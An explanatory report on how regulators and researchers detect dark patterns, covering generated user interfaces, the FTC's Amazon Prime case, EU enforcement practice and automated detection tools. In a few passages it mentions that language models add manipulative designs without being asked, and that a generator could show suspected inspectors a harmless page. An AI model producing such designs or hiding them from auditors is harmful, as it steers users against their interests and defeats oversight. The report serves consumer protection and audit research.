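# Auditing user interfaces that are generated for one person and then discarded

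## How generated interfaces work and why audits have relied on seeing a page twice

A generated interface is a screen or small application that a language model writes or assembles at the moment of use, for one user or one request. Suppose two people ask the same assistant to help them choose a streaming subscription. The first gets a table of three plans with a slider for the number of viewers. The second gets a short questionnaire that ends in one large button for the annual plan, with the monthly plan in small grey type underneath. Both people close the conversation, and the service keeps no copy of either screen. If the second person complains, an investigator who types in the same request will probably get a screen different from both.

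If the monthly plan would have suited the second person better, the small grey type is a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives, pressures or obstructs users so that they choose against their own interests. Some regulators and researchers prefer the term deceptive design pattern. Investigators have mostly found such designs through audits, which are planned examinations of a system by outsiders, with evidence that others can check. An auditor of a website opens a page, records it and returns to it later, so the page has to persist between visits.

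### From a prompt to a working page

Google launched its system for generating interfaces, called generative UI (user interface), on 18 November 2025. The launch post, *Generative UI* by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025), describes Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with three additions: access to tools, detailed system instructions, and post-processing of the model's output. The model, these additions and the data the model receives together make up the generator. A paper with the same main title, *Generative UI* by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), explains how the system works and prints about 3,000 words of instructions from an early research prototype. The live product may well use different instructions, but the paper makes the order of the steps clear.

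Before the model writes anything, the system combines the user's request with the conversation so far and the instructions, then adds the current date and, if the user shares it, an estimated location. The model can therefore receive different inputs from two people who ask the same question.

Next the model plans. Its instructions require it to interpret the request, choose a suitable interactive application, list the searches and images it needs, propose about a dozen features, and discard the weak or unverified ones. The instructions strongly favour interactivity, so a user who asks for the time should get a working clock application, even though a line of text would do. The model must search the web for facts about named people, places or brands rather than rely on memory. A server provides the search and image tools and can return results to the model or send them straight to the user's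 browser.

The model then writes one complete web page in HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Small programs called post-processors repair the page before it reaches the user. In the prototype, they inserted the keys that services such as Google Maps require, corrected styling and parsing errors, removed citations that the model had wrongly put inside the JavaScript, and added a script to detect and report errors in the user's browser. The browser then runs the page without further changes. Generating the page can take a minute or two, but the wait is about half as long if the user starts using it when it is only partly drawn.

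The prototype's instructions forbid the page from using the browser's local storage, so the page leaves nothing there for an investigator to recover. Its images come from addresses that call a server when the page loads, either to search for a picture or to generate one from a description. Saving the code therefore may not preserve what the user saw, because opening the file again would repeat the image requests, and a generated picture could come back different.

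The instructions also affect pages on many different subjects. When Leviathan and colleagues replaced the short section on style with a more detailed one called "Wizard Green", pages on unrelated subjects all took on that style, including in their images and icons. When they removed the section on the system's core philosophy and its examples, raters liked the pages less. These changes affected looks and quality, but an operator could presumably change the prominence of a paid plan in the same way, and an auditor couldn't tell from a single page that an instruction was the cause.

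### What raters preferred

To find out whether people want such pages, Leviathan and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and dropped eight as potentially nonsensical or sensitive. They added a second set of 100 prompts that mostly ask for information. For each prompt, they collected five kinds of answer and showed them in pairs to raters, who could prefer either answer or stay neutral. Two raters judged each comparison. The human-made answers came from freelance web developers, who were paid $100 to $130 per site, spent about three to five hours on each, and could use AI tools. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of many pairwise contests into one scale.

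| Kind of answer | Elo rating, LMArena prompts | Elo rating, information-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Website by a human expert | 1800.3 | 1821.5 |
| Generated interface | 1736.2 | 1727.3 |
| Chatbot text with headings and lists | 1437.7 | 1385.5 |
| Top Google Search result | 1352.2 | 1424.3 |
| Plain chatbot text | 1173.7 | 1141.4 |

Raters preferred the generated page to formatted chatbot text in 82.8% of comparisons on the LMArena prompts and 90.5% on the information-seeking ones. On the LMArena prompts, they preferred the generated page to the freelancers' work in 35.3% of comparisons, preferred the freelancers' work in 50.0%, and were neutral in the rest, which is why the paper calls the generated pages at least comparable in half of cases. The ability is recent. On the LMArena prompts, Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced output errors 60% of the time, while Gemini 2.5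 Pro and Gemini 3 produced none.

Raters saw finished pages, so the time it took to generate them did not count against the generator, and Google's staff were testing Google's own system. A larger problem for an audit is that preference is a poor guide to fairness. Raters chose the answer they liked better, and they could prefer a page that steers people smoothly.

A group at Stanford University got a similar result with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 model. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paid annotators to compare generated interfaces with the same model's chat answers on 100 test queries, and took the majority view of three annotators on each. The annotators preferred the generated interface in 84% of cases and the chat answer in 12%. The gap was widest on visual appeal, at 89% to 3%. The overall margin narrowed to 69% against 30% when the chat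 answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The Stanford generator also optimises each page before anyone sees it. For every query, a model writes a scoring rubric. The generator scores several candidate pages against the rubric and uses the best one as the starting point for the next round, until a page scores at least 90 out of 100 or five rounds have passed. The rubrics in the study cover qualities such as clarity and visual structure. A shop could score pages on likely sales instead, and each customer would see only the page that scored highest.

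### Where people meet these screens

Google first offered generative UI as an experiment in the Gemini app and, for paying subscribers in the United States, in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. In May 2026, Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) reported that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users and announced that generative UI in Search would be free for everyone that summer. On 19 August, *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) reported that generative UI had launched worldwide in English in AI Mode and had started to reach AI Overviews, the summaries in ordinary search results. A search for "ph scale" can now bring up an interactive diagram. The trade publication Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google did not say when it would finish the roll-out in AI Overviews, and that the custom layout appears whenever Google's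 model determines that it would be helpful, even if the user has not asked for one.

OpenAI followed in October 2026 with Intelligent UI, which puts clickable charts, forms and calculators inside ChatGPT's answers. Paying users got it from 7 October and free users from the next day, according to the Chinese technology columnist AI价值官 (2026), in *模型长出交互界面，“手搓”AI应用要全面退潮了？*. The columnist contrasts it with Anthropic's Artifacts, a 2024 feature that opens generated tools in a separate window where users can keep editing and sharing them. Intelligent UI is meant for immediate use within an everyday answer. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, tried it on four everyday tasks and judged it not ready for general use.

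Most of the published examples concern learning and planning, which are not the first places to look for manipulation. But Google is bringing generated screens, purchases and personal data into the same products. Its May announcement also listed, as separate features, a shopping cart that works across Search and the Gemini app and an option to connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode.

### An operating system with no fixed screens

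A Google prototype from June 2025 takes the idea further than any of these products by having the model generate every screen of a simulated computer desktop (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025, *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite*). At each click, the model writes the next screen from a fixed set of rules and a small record of the click. The rules, called the "UI constitution", keep the general look steady. The record might show that the user pressed "Save Note" in the notepad, along with what the note contained.

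The model can also receive a trace of the user's last several actions, and the content then depends on those actions. The model may generate a different calculator for someone who has just visited a shopping cart than for someone who has just visited a travel booking app. The developers can lengthen or shorten the trace to trade relevance against variety.

By default the prototype starts afresh every time, so a user who opens the same folder twice may find entirely different contents. Because people will not always want this, Shin and colleagues added an optional cache that stores each screen during a session and serves it again on a return visit. Although the prototype is only a demonstration, the cache shows that discarding generated pages is a design decision that a system's developers can reverse. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?*, a guide for business customers, similarly recommends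 that commercial systems save time by reusing earlier screen structures when a new query resembles an old one.

### Free code and component catalogues

Google Cloud arranges interface generators on a scale by how much freedom they give the model. At one end, the model picks from a library of hand-built parts. At the other end, it writes raw code, as in the system Leviathan and colleagues describe. In between, the model describes the screen in a structured format and other software draws it.

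A2UI, an open format that Google released in December 2025, falls in the middle. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) explains that the application the user has open, called the client, keeps a component catalogue, which is a fixed set of approved interface parts such as cards, buttons and text fields. The model may request only parts from this catalogue. It sends the request as data, not executable code, and the client draws the result in its own style. Google designed the format for security, because code from a model can be dangerous to run, especially when the model belongs to another company and runs on a remote server.

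The two designs leave an outsider with different things to inspect. With free code, anyone who has the page open can read its source, and anyone who saves it before it is discarded can study every script. But the findings do not carry over to the next page, and the instructions that shaped both pages stay on the company's servers. A catalogue persists from one user to the next, so an auditor with access to it could examine each part once, confirm for instance that no checkbox can appear already ticked, and rely on that for every screen until the catalogue changes. The model's requests are also compact and uniform, so a program could compare thousands of them.

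A catalogue does not rule out dark patterns, because it limits only the parts, and the model still decides which ones to use, in what order and with what words. The model can label an approved button "No, I enjoy wasting money" or leave out an approved cancel button. Different clients can also draw the same request differently, so an auditor would need both the request and the version of the client that drew it. Products may also mix the two designs. Google describes generative UI in Search as both using its model's coding abilities and assembling components in real time.

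Software developers already face a similar problem to auditors. They often check websites with visual regression tests, which compare the current screen with a stored picture of an earlier one and flag any difference. Google Cloud warns that these tests fail more easily on generated interfaces, where the layout can change from one run to the next without anything being wrong. It advises developers to test instead whether the necessary parts, such as a particular button, are present and working, wherever they appear on the screen. An auditor could use the same method to look for missing cancel buttons, but it would be less useful for detecting a working button that misleads users.

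### The designs that auditors look for

Dark patterns are older than language models, and most people have encountered them. For example, a service lets customers join with one click but makes them phone to cancel. The button for declining travel insurance reads "No thanks, I'll take my chances with my family's safety". A countdown clock runs down on an offer that never ends. A shop adds a fee on the last page of the checkout. A consent box is already ticked when the page loads.

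Researchers and regulators have drawn up many lists of such designs, with overlapping categories and different names for the same trick. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, merged ten of these lists into a single scheme of 64 types on three levels. The top level holds five broad strategies:

- obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be;
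- sneaking, which hides, disguises or delays information;
- interface interference, which uses the layout to favour some choices over others;
- forced action, which demands something extra before the user can proceed;
- social engineering, which exploits pressures such as urgency or shame.

The middle level is the particular approach, and the bottom level is its concrete form on the screen. The countdown clock is a bottom-level type under urgency, which falls under social engineering. Later studies use the scheme so that they count the same things. The levels may also be useful for generated interfaces, because a model can give the same strategy a new form for every user, and a detector that knows only the familiar forms could miss it.

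Researchers have found in tests that language models add dark patterns to interfaces without being asked. These tests do not establish whether a deployed service has shown manipulative generated screens to individual users. Google's announcements and the two preference studies do not provide evidence on this either, since they cover what the technology can do and what people like. A lack of public complaints would not settle the question, because a user who sees a screen that nobody else sees has nothing to compare it with.

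### What inspection has assumed

Auditors of ordinary websites assume that they can return to a page, that other users see roughly the same page, and that a recorded copy represents what the public saw.

Investigators return to a page because some dark patterns only show up in the difference between two visits. For example, a countdown clock that gives a shopper ten minutes to accept an offer is false if the same offer is there the next day with a fresh ten minutes. A second visit also allows someone else to check the first investigator's findings, and shows whether a company has made a change that it promised. Personalisation, which means changing what a service shows based on data about the user, already makes this harder, since an investigator may need the same account, location and browsing history to reach the same version. But somebody wrote that version, and the company can usually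 find it again. When a model writes the page on the spot, the same request from the same account can produce a different page, as with the folders in the prototype by Shin and colleagues. The investigator can still learn how often the generator produces false clocks by repeating the request a thousand times, but this does not establish what the complainant saw.

When users see roughly the same page, an auditor can learn from one visit what millions of people see, and complaints from different users corroborate one another. Ordinary personalisation shows different pages to different groups of users. In an A/B test, for example, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results, and an auditor who poses as several kinds of customer can hope to see both. When a generator writes code freely, there is no fixed list of versions to check. Ten people who complain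 about a subscription screen may have seen ten different screens. Those screens could still share a cause, such as one sentence in the system instructions, but none of the ten people can see that sentence.

A screenshot or an archived page has been good evidence because it indicated what the site was showing at the time. Personalisation makes this less reliable, since an automated crawler that never logs in may record a version that no paying customer gets. With a generated screen, the copy may be the only trace left. It can show exactly what one person saw, but not how many others saw something similar. If the company replies that the screen was a rare slip, a single copy cannot establish whether such screens appear one time in ten or one in a million. The company can also question whether the copy is real, because the original is gone and a capable model could produce a convincing fake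 in minutes. Unless the service has stored its own record, the person who was steered towards the annual plan has only a picture that the company can say it cannot confirm.

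## The Amazon Prime case and how regulators prove manipulation

In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued Amazon, accusing it of tricking people into joining Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and streaming. By then the FTC had copies of the screens from several years, as well as emails, design reviews and experiment results from inside the company. On 25 September 2025, three days after a jury trial began, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

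The case rested on records of what customers saw and of what Amazon knew and decided. The most detailed public account of both is the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023). It consists of allegations, which the company neither admitted nor denied when it settled, and the public version omits many of the figures.

### How customers joined

Most people who join Prime start with a free trial that Amazon offers while they are buying something else. Until October 2022, a shopper on a desktop computer could see the offer on several pages in a row.

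According to the FTC, Amazon preselected the fastest delivery on the shipping page, which came with a free trial of Prime. The page did not state the price of Prime or that it would renew. The next page collected a payment method without mentioning Prime, although Amazon would later charge the membership to that card.

The shopper then saw a page that Amazon called the Universal Prime Decision Page. A large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled the shopper. To decline, the shopper had to find a blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and renewal terms were in small print at the bottom. A shopper who pressed the orange button and then abandoned the purchase still became a member.

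Shoppers who declined Prime could see two more offers on the final checkout page, one as a button and one as a delivery option. The order total on that page left out the price of Prime. In a later phone version, a panel with the enrolment button covered the lower half of the screen, and shoppers had to scroll or press a small arrow right beside that button to read the full terms.

Amazon personalised its decision page using the customer's earlier dealings with the company, eligibility for Prime and the items in the cart, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), issued shortly before the trial. The judge therefore printed "example" screens, with footnotes explaining that the wording varied. But the page had a name, a fixed purpose and a limited number of versions, so the FTC could attach copies from May 2018, October 2018, February 2020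 and July 2020 to its complaint and describe what they had in common.

### How customers left

Amazon internally called its online process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Customers could join in one or two clicks. To cancel, they had to go through four pages with fifteen options, which took at least six clicks, or at least eight on a phone.

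To cancel, a customer first had to open the Prime account page, press "Manage Membership" and then press "End Membership", which opened the cancellation process but did not end the membership. The first page of that process listed the benefits the customer had used and linked to films, music and shopping deals. The second offered other payment plans and discounts. The third had five choices, and only the last, at the bottom of the page, ended the membership at once. The pages also had many links and buttons that took the customer out of the process without cancelling.

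Some of the labels were misleading too. For years, the button that led from the first page to the second had labels such as "Cancel My Benefits", though pressing it cancelled nothing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but American customers did not get the new label until October 2022. Amazon introduced a shorter process in the United States in spring 2023, a few months before the FTC sued.

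The click counts were good evidence because they were easy to check. Amazon launched Iliad in 2016 and left it largely unchanged in the United States for about seven years, so anyone with a Prime account could count the steps and expect someone else to get the same number.

### What the law required and what the judge decided

In its complaint, the FTC sorted Amazon's designs into six kinds of dark pattern: forced action, interface interference, obstruction, misdirection, sneaking and confirmshaming (wording the refusal so that people feel guilty about choosing it). Four of these are also top-level strategies in the scheme by Gray, Santos and colleagues. The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), under which none of the six is an offence.

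ROSCA covers online sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is a common example. The seller must:

- disclose all the important terms clearly before taking the customer's billing information;
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging;
- provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

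The FTC accused Amazon of breaking all three requirements. It also accused Amazon of violating the older FTC Act, which bans unfair practices in general, by charging people without their consent.

Amazon replied that ROSCA did not apply to Prime because customers accept the offer once, by pressing a button, and the later charges follow from that agreement. Judge John Chun rejected this argument on 17 September 2025. Amazon does treat silence as acceptance, because it keeps billing members until they cancel and turns trials into paid memberships in the same way.

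The judge also found that Amazon had broken the first requirement, because it took customers' billing information before it disclosed all the important terms. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the judge also rejected Amazon's remaining defences, including the argument that the law was too vague. The jury still had to decide whether the disclosures were clear, and the judge had made no finding against Amazon on consent or on the difficulty of cancelling.

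The only violation the judge found before trial therefore depended on the order of the screens. The FTC had to show that the payment step came before the full terms, not that anyone at Amazon meant to mislead or that any particular customer was confused.

### What the company's own records added

The internal evidence concerned what Amazon's managers knew, which mattered because the FTC can obtain civil penalties for breaches of ROSCA only if the company knew, or clearly should have known, that its conduct was unlawful.

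The most informative records describe experiments. The FTC says that in 2018 an Amazon team tested clearer wording on a small share of American customers. The team changed the button from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the decline link to "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Fewer people joined, and managers ended the project. In June 2019 Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, told staff to improve the screens only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced several of the clearer designs for American customers. This again hurt membership numbers, and in December Prime's managers decided to return to the earlier version permanently.

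If an outsider argues that a screen misleads people, the company can answer that customers understood it. An experiment is harder to dispute. Prime stayed the same while the wording changed, so the fall in sign-ups must have come largely from the wording. The plainer page may also have put off some people who would have joined willingly, so the lost sign-ups would not necessarily all have been mistakes. The public complaint does not show how large the falls were.

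Amazon had other records relevant to that gap. It surveyed customers who cancelled, and some said they did so because they had never meant to sign up. In September 2020 it estimated how many members did not know they had joined. In one document, staff called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer". Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented, and its data showed that some people who started to cancel but gave up used no Prime services for the next 30 days.

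Amazon disputed what this evidence meant. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers joined unintentionally, and the company pointed to a team whose job was to reduce shoppers' frustrations. The three executives the FTC sued along with Amazon, including Grandinetti, testified that they did not believe the screens were deceptive. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington treated the question as disputed, and the case settled before a jury could decide it.

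The FTC also had great trouble getting the documents, which it first demanded in March 2021. Amazon proposed searching the files of eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant material. A year later, it had handed over fewer than 9,000 documents. In March 2022 the news site Business Insider published leaked internal information about Prime enrolment. The FTC then saw that Amazon had not disclosed much of it, and demanded more. The FTC said it might never have discovered the gap without the article.

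### The settlement

Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, put the trial's expected length at 30 days. Instead, both sides agreed to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), which the judge signed. Amazon must pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and put $1.5 billion into a fund for refunds. The FTC called the penalty its largest ever for an FTC rule violation and estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, quoted Amazon as saying that it and its executives had "always followed the law".

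The refunds go first to American customers who joined through one of the disputed enrolment routes between June 2019 and June 2025 and then used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. They automatically get back their membership fees, up to $51. Others who used Prime a little more can file a claim, including people who tried to cancel and failed.

The order also requires every sign-up page for Prime to state the price and use the word "renews" or something similar. The button for joining must mention Prime. Amazon must provide a clear option to decline, so it can't make customers say that they don't want free shipping. Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming". These terms bind Amazon for ten years and two of the executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, for three.

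Most of the sign-up terms would also work for generated interfaces, because they require particular items on every page, whatever the layout. A program could check thousands of generated sign-up screens for the price and the word "renews". Google Cloud similarly advises developers to test for necessary parts.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC had also tried to set a standard for the whole market. Its "click-to-cancel" rule would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. In July 2025, about two months before the Amazon settlement, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the FTC had skipped a required step in making it.

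That left ROSCA, which still requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges. But ROSCA does not define "simple", so the FTC has to argue its meaning company by company. The law firm Proskauer judged that the court's decision made little practical difference, because companies must still meet the FTC's expectations and the Amazon order achieves many of the same aims.

This may be true for large companies with careful lawyers. But the order binds only Amazon, and other companies can argue that their screens are different. If the FTC adopted a new rule on subscriptions, it would replace the order's terms on disclosure, consent and cancellation even for Amazon.

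### If every customer had seen a different screen

If Amazon had used a generator to write each customer's checkout and cancellation pages and had kept no copies, some of the FTC's evidence would have been much weaker, but some would have been almost as strong.

| Evidence in the Amazon case | What it helped to prove | Its value if every screen were different and unsaved |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the checkout pages | Amazon took billing information before giving the full terms | Weak: one copy shows one customer's route |
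| Number of clicks needed to cancel | Leaving was harder than joining | Weak: the number could change at each attempt |
| Staff reviews of particular buttons and links | Managers knew about specific faults | Uncertain: staff may never have looked at the screens |
| Experiments with clearer designs | The design itself raised sign-ups | Good, if the company compared different instructions to the generator |
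| Managers' decisions about sign-up targets | Managers put growth ahead of clarity | Good |
| Cancellation surveys, complaints and unused memberships | Many people had joined without meaning to | Good: these records do not depend on the screens |

The judge found only one violation before trial, and the evidence for it is among the weakest items in the table. If each customer had seen a different checkout, the FTC could not have shown the judge a standard sequence in which payment came before the terms. At best, it could have made many test purchases and reported how often that happened.

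Amazon would still have its records of billing and use, because it needs them to run the business. If millions of people pay for a service and hardly use it, and many of them say on leaving that they never meant to join, something is probably wrong with the way they joined. An investigator can use such records to decide where to look, but not to identify which screens were at fault or to separate people who were tricked from people who joined willingly and forgot.

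Amazon could identify the customers to refund partly because the disputed pages had names, and the order covers "any version" of them. A company that generated its pages for each customer could not list those who had gone through a manipulative version. It could still find everyone who had paid for a year and used the service no more than three times. A settlement could use that test alone, though it would probably refund some people whose screens had been fair.

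Proving what a company knew might change the most. Amazon's staff could criticise the blue link because they could all see the same one, and the 2018 experiment tested their criticism. When a model writes the pages, it may produce a misleading button that no employee has designed, approved or seen. The closest equivalents to the Amazon memos would be the instructions staff gave the generator, the results they rewarded it for, and the complaints they received afterwards. A company that told its generator to increase sign-ups, saw complaints rise and changed nothing would be in a position much like the one the FTC described at Amazon, but a company that never checked could say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not know its pages were misleading.

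Companies therefore have some reason not to keep copies unless the law requires it. The Amazon order does require the company to store each unique enrolment and cancellation screen. Lawyers at Proskauer concluded more generally that compliance can now depend on the feel of the on-screen flow, "captured and auditable over time".

### Seven steps from a suspicion to a sanction

The court papers show what the FTC ended up with, but only a little of how regulators choose and build cases. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the European Union about that work between January and April 2025. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and one each for a policy-making organisation, a non-governmental organisation and a business. Rossi and Parkin found them through personal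 contacts and recommendations, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practice than of how common any view is.

From these accounts, Rossi and Parkin put together seven steps, though not every organisation takes all of them:

1. **Prevention.** Authorities publish guidance and offer businesses ways to check their own designs.
2. **Sweep.** Staff or programs collect large numbers of interfaces to see whether there is a problem and how big it is.
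3. **Screening.** Staff choose which cases to pursue, guided by complaints, press coverage, company size and the authority's priorities.
4. **Further information.** Investigators look for facts that the screen can't supply. They may write to the company, consult official registers or inspect its premises without warning.
5. **Establishing a violation.** Legal experts compare the evidence with the law and earlier judgments.
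6. **Action.** The authority asks for changes, or imposes a fine. Smaller businesses often get a chance to fix the problem first.
7. **Checking.** Some authorities return later to see whether the company has made the changes and kept them.

Sweeps and later checks depend most directly on stable pages. One interviewee worried that a company might restore the old design after a year, as Amazon did within months in 2020. If a generator produced the pages, an inspector who returned and found a screen with no manipulative design would not know whether the company had changed the generator's instructions or that one screen had happened to turn out that way.

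### The 2024 sweeps

Two international sweeps in early 2024 show how many websites and apps authorities can review by hand. In one, members of the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one dark pattern on 75.7% and two or more on 66.8%. In the other, privacy authorities in the Global Privacy Enforcement Network examined about 1,000 websites and apps and found at least one deceptive design on 97%.

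The authorities chose which services to examine, so these percentages do not measure how common dark patterns are across the internet. The authorities also counted designs without deciding whether any broke the law. Still, the sweeps found dark patterns on so many services that no authority could investigate them all. A consumer protection official told Rossi and Parkin that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Authorities therefore tend to run campaigns against one practice or one sector at a time.

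Generated interfaces would make this shortage worse. An authority that now visits 642 services once would have to visit each one many times, posing as different kinds of customers, to learn how often a dark pattern appeared. Programs could make the visits, but interviewees also raised concerns about collecting more data than an authority can process. Someone still has to review each result before it can support a legal case.

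### From a dark pattern to a legal violation

Most of the practitioners did not look for dark patterns as such. The official quoted in the study's title said that even the mention of a dark pattern meant nothing to them, because they needed a violation of the law. A data protection official found the term useful for studies but did not use it in casework.

The EU's highest court has ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to the use of personal data, so a screenshot of one provides most of the evidence needed to prove a violation. Many designs are harder to judge. A low-stock message is unlawful if it is false, but the screen doesn't show how many items are in the warehouse. Investigators may have to read a page's code to learn whether its countdown clock restarts. Officials are also unsure how judges will apply newer EU laws to particular designs, because courts have decided few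 cases under them.

In the Amazon case, the FTC's six kinds of dark pattern helped explain the screens, but the judge's ruling depended on whether Amazon disclosed the terms before collecting customers' billing information.

### The chain of proof

Evidence that reaches a court must also withstand the company's attempts to discredit it. A data protection official spoke of a "chain of proof" from the first capture to the final decision. Investigators take screenshots that show the time and record whole visits on video, sometimes continuously when a page contains a countdown clock. They note how they collected the material, including which browser they used, because results can vary between browsers. The company and the court must be able to examine both the data and the method.

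Rossi and Parkin reviewed nine detection tools built by academics and found that the ones that collect data from websites usually do not record the time of capture. A lawyer could use that omission to attack the evidence in court, though it hardly matters for a study of how common a design is.

An investigator examining a generated interface would want to save the page's code and images, a video of how it behaved, the exact request, and details of the account and device. Even a perfect record would cover only what the investigator saw. The practitioners reported that some businesses may already try to evade inspection by blocking visits from government internet addresses. A generator that received a visitor's internet address could show a suspected inspector a harmless page with nothing unusual on it.

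### Language models as investigators' tools

The practitioners disagreed about using language models to find dark patterns. One consumer protection official compared a new tool with human staff on a set of websites and was surprised that the tool found more possible dark patterns. Staff did not always agree with its suggestions, but thought many of them worth following up. But a data protection official found it very hard to take a model's output at face value, and interviewees reported errors, such as a tool wrongly flagging information as missing. They also did not know whether courts would accept such evidence, and the rules differ between EU countries.

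People may have disagreed partly because they had different steps in mind. During screening, a false alarm only takes up some staff time, so a tool that detects designs nobody had thought of can be worth using even if its accuracy is modest. When an authority has to establish a violation, an unexplained error could cause the case to fail. No one in the study thought that legal proceedings could rely on automated tools alone. Confidentiality is also an obstacle, because the most capable models often run on another company's servers and investigators can't freely send them material from an open case.

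## An AI agent that inspected the request forms of 456 data brokers

An authority can accept some false alarms from a screening tool, but only as many as its staff have time to check. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) provides figures for estimating how many false alarms to expect. The researchers tested an AI agent, a language model that operates a web browser by itself, on the websites of 456 data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal information. Californian law requires these companies to let people request a copy of their own information. The agent went through each broker's request process and reported any dark patterns it found.

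On sites that people had already checked, 88% of the agent's reports were correct. Most of its reports would be wrong if it searched for something rare, and dark patterns may be rare among the screens that a generator produces.

### Sorting text from 11,000 shops

Large-scale automated detection began with shopping sites. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) wrote a crawler that found product pages, added items to the cart and continued towards the checkout, as a customer would. It covered about 53,000 pages on about 11,000 sites, saving the code, screenshots and all visible text, which came to about 13 million pieces.

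After removing duplicates, the researchers used a program to group the remaining 1.3 million pieces of text into 10,277 clusters by similar wording. They judged for themselves which text contained dark patterns. One researcher picked out 1,768 clusters that might contain one, and the team checked those by hand against the screenshots and live sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites studied.

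Mathur and colleagues call this a minimum because the clustering used only text, so they came across a greyed-out button only if its wording also caught their attention. The crawler also got stuck fairly often, reaching the checkout from 66 of 100 product pages in a test.

This method depends on shops reusing the same phrases, which puts similar messages in the same cluster. The program also ignored any word that appeared in fewer than 100 pieces of text. If a generator reworded its messages for each customer, many of those messages might never form a cluster.

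The crawler went back to the sites every four hours for five days to identify false countdown timers. Of the 393 timers in the study, 157 were deceptive because the clock restarted or the offer remained available after time ran out. The researchers also read the pages' code, which takes only one visit, and found that some sites randomly generated the number of people "currently viewing" a product. A saved copy of a generated page could reveal the same trick if it included the code and if the number was made up in the browser rather than on the company's server.

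### Screenshots and hand-written rules

Two tools from 2023 are classifiers, programs that automatically label an interface as containing or not containing a given dark pattern. *AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) needs only a screenshot. It looks for icons that can signal a dark pattern, such as rating stars and switches, and compares the text with common phrases about low stock or expiring sales. It then measures the brightness and size of neighbouring elements, since a large bright button beside a small dim one may be steering people. It combines these clues to name at most two likely dark patterns.

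*Unveiling the Tricks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach for phone apps. Its tool, UIGuard, identifies the position, type, text, colour and state of each element in a screenshot, then applies hand-written rules to detect 14 types of dark pattern.

Researchers usually score a classifier on precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the real dark patterns that it finds. AidUI had 66% precision and 67% recall on 501 screenshots. UIGuard had 82% precision and 77% recall on 6,352 app screens. The test sets differed, so the gap does not show that UIGuard's method was better.

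Both tools examine one screen at a time. Mansur and colleagues listed 27 types of dark pattern but designed AidUI for ten that show up clearly on a single screen. They left out slipping an extra item into the basket, for example, because a program has to follow several actions to notice it. The rules also depend on matching phrases, so they miss a free trial that leads to a charge the screen does not mention.

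*Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (2024) describes AutoBot, a tool that uses screenshots because a page's code can differ from one visit to the next while its appearance stays more consistent. The appearance of a generated interface also changes.

### Language models that read pictures

The next tools replaced most of the rules with multimodal language models, which can process images as well as text. In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented DPGuard. An ordinary classifier first decides whether a screenshot contains any dark pattern, and if it does, a language model names the type. They assembled 6,725 labelled images to develop and test DPGuard, then ran it on screens from 2,000 popular apps and websites. It found at least one dark pattern on 25.7% of the apps and 49.0% of the websites.

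Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 11% of shopping sites in 2019, while DPGuard found them on 49% of websites. This difference is not good evidence of a rise in prevalence, the share of all interfaces that really contain a dark pattern, because the two studies searched differently. Mathur and colleagues searched text on the way to a checkout, whereas DPGuard examined whole pictures and used a broader list of dark patterns. Shi and colleagues also widened the category of disguised advertisements to include banners at the top and bottom of the screen.

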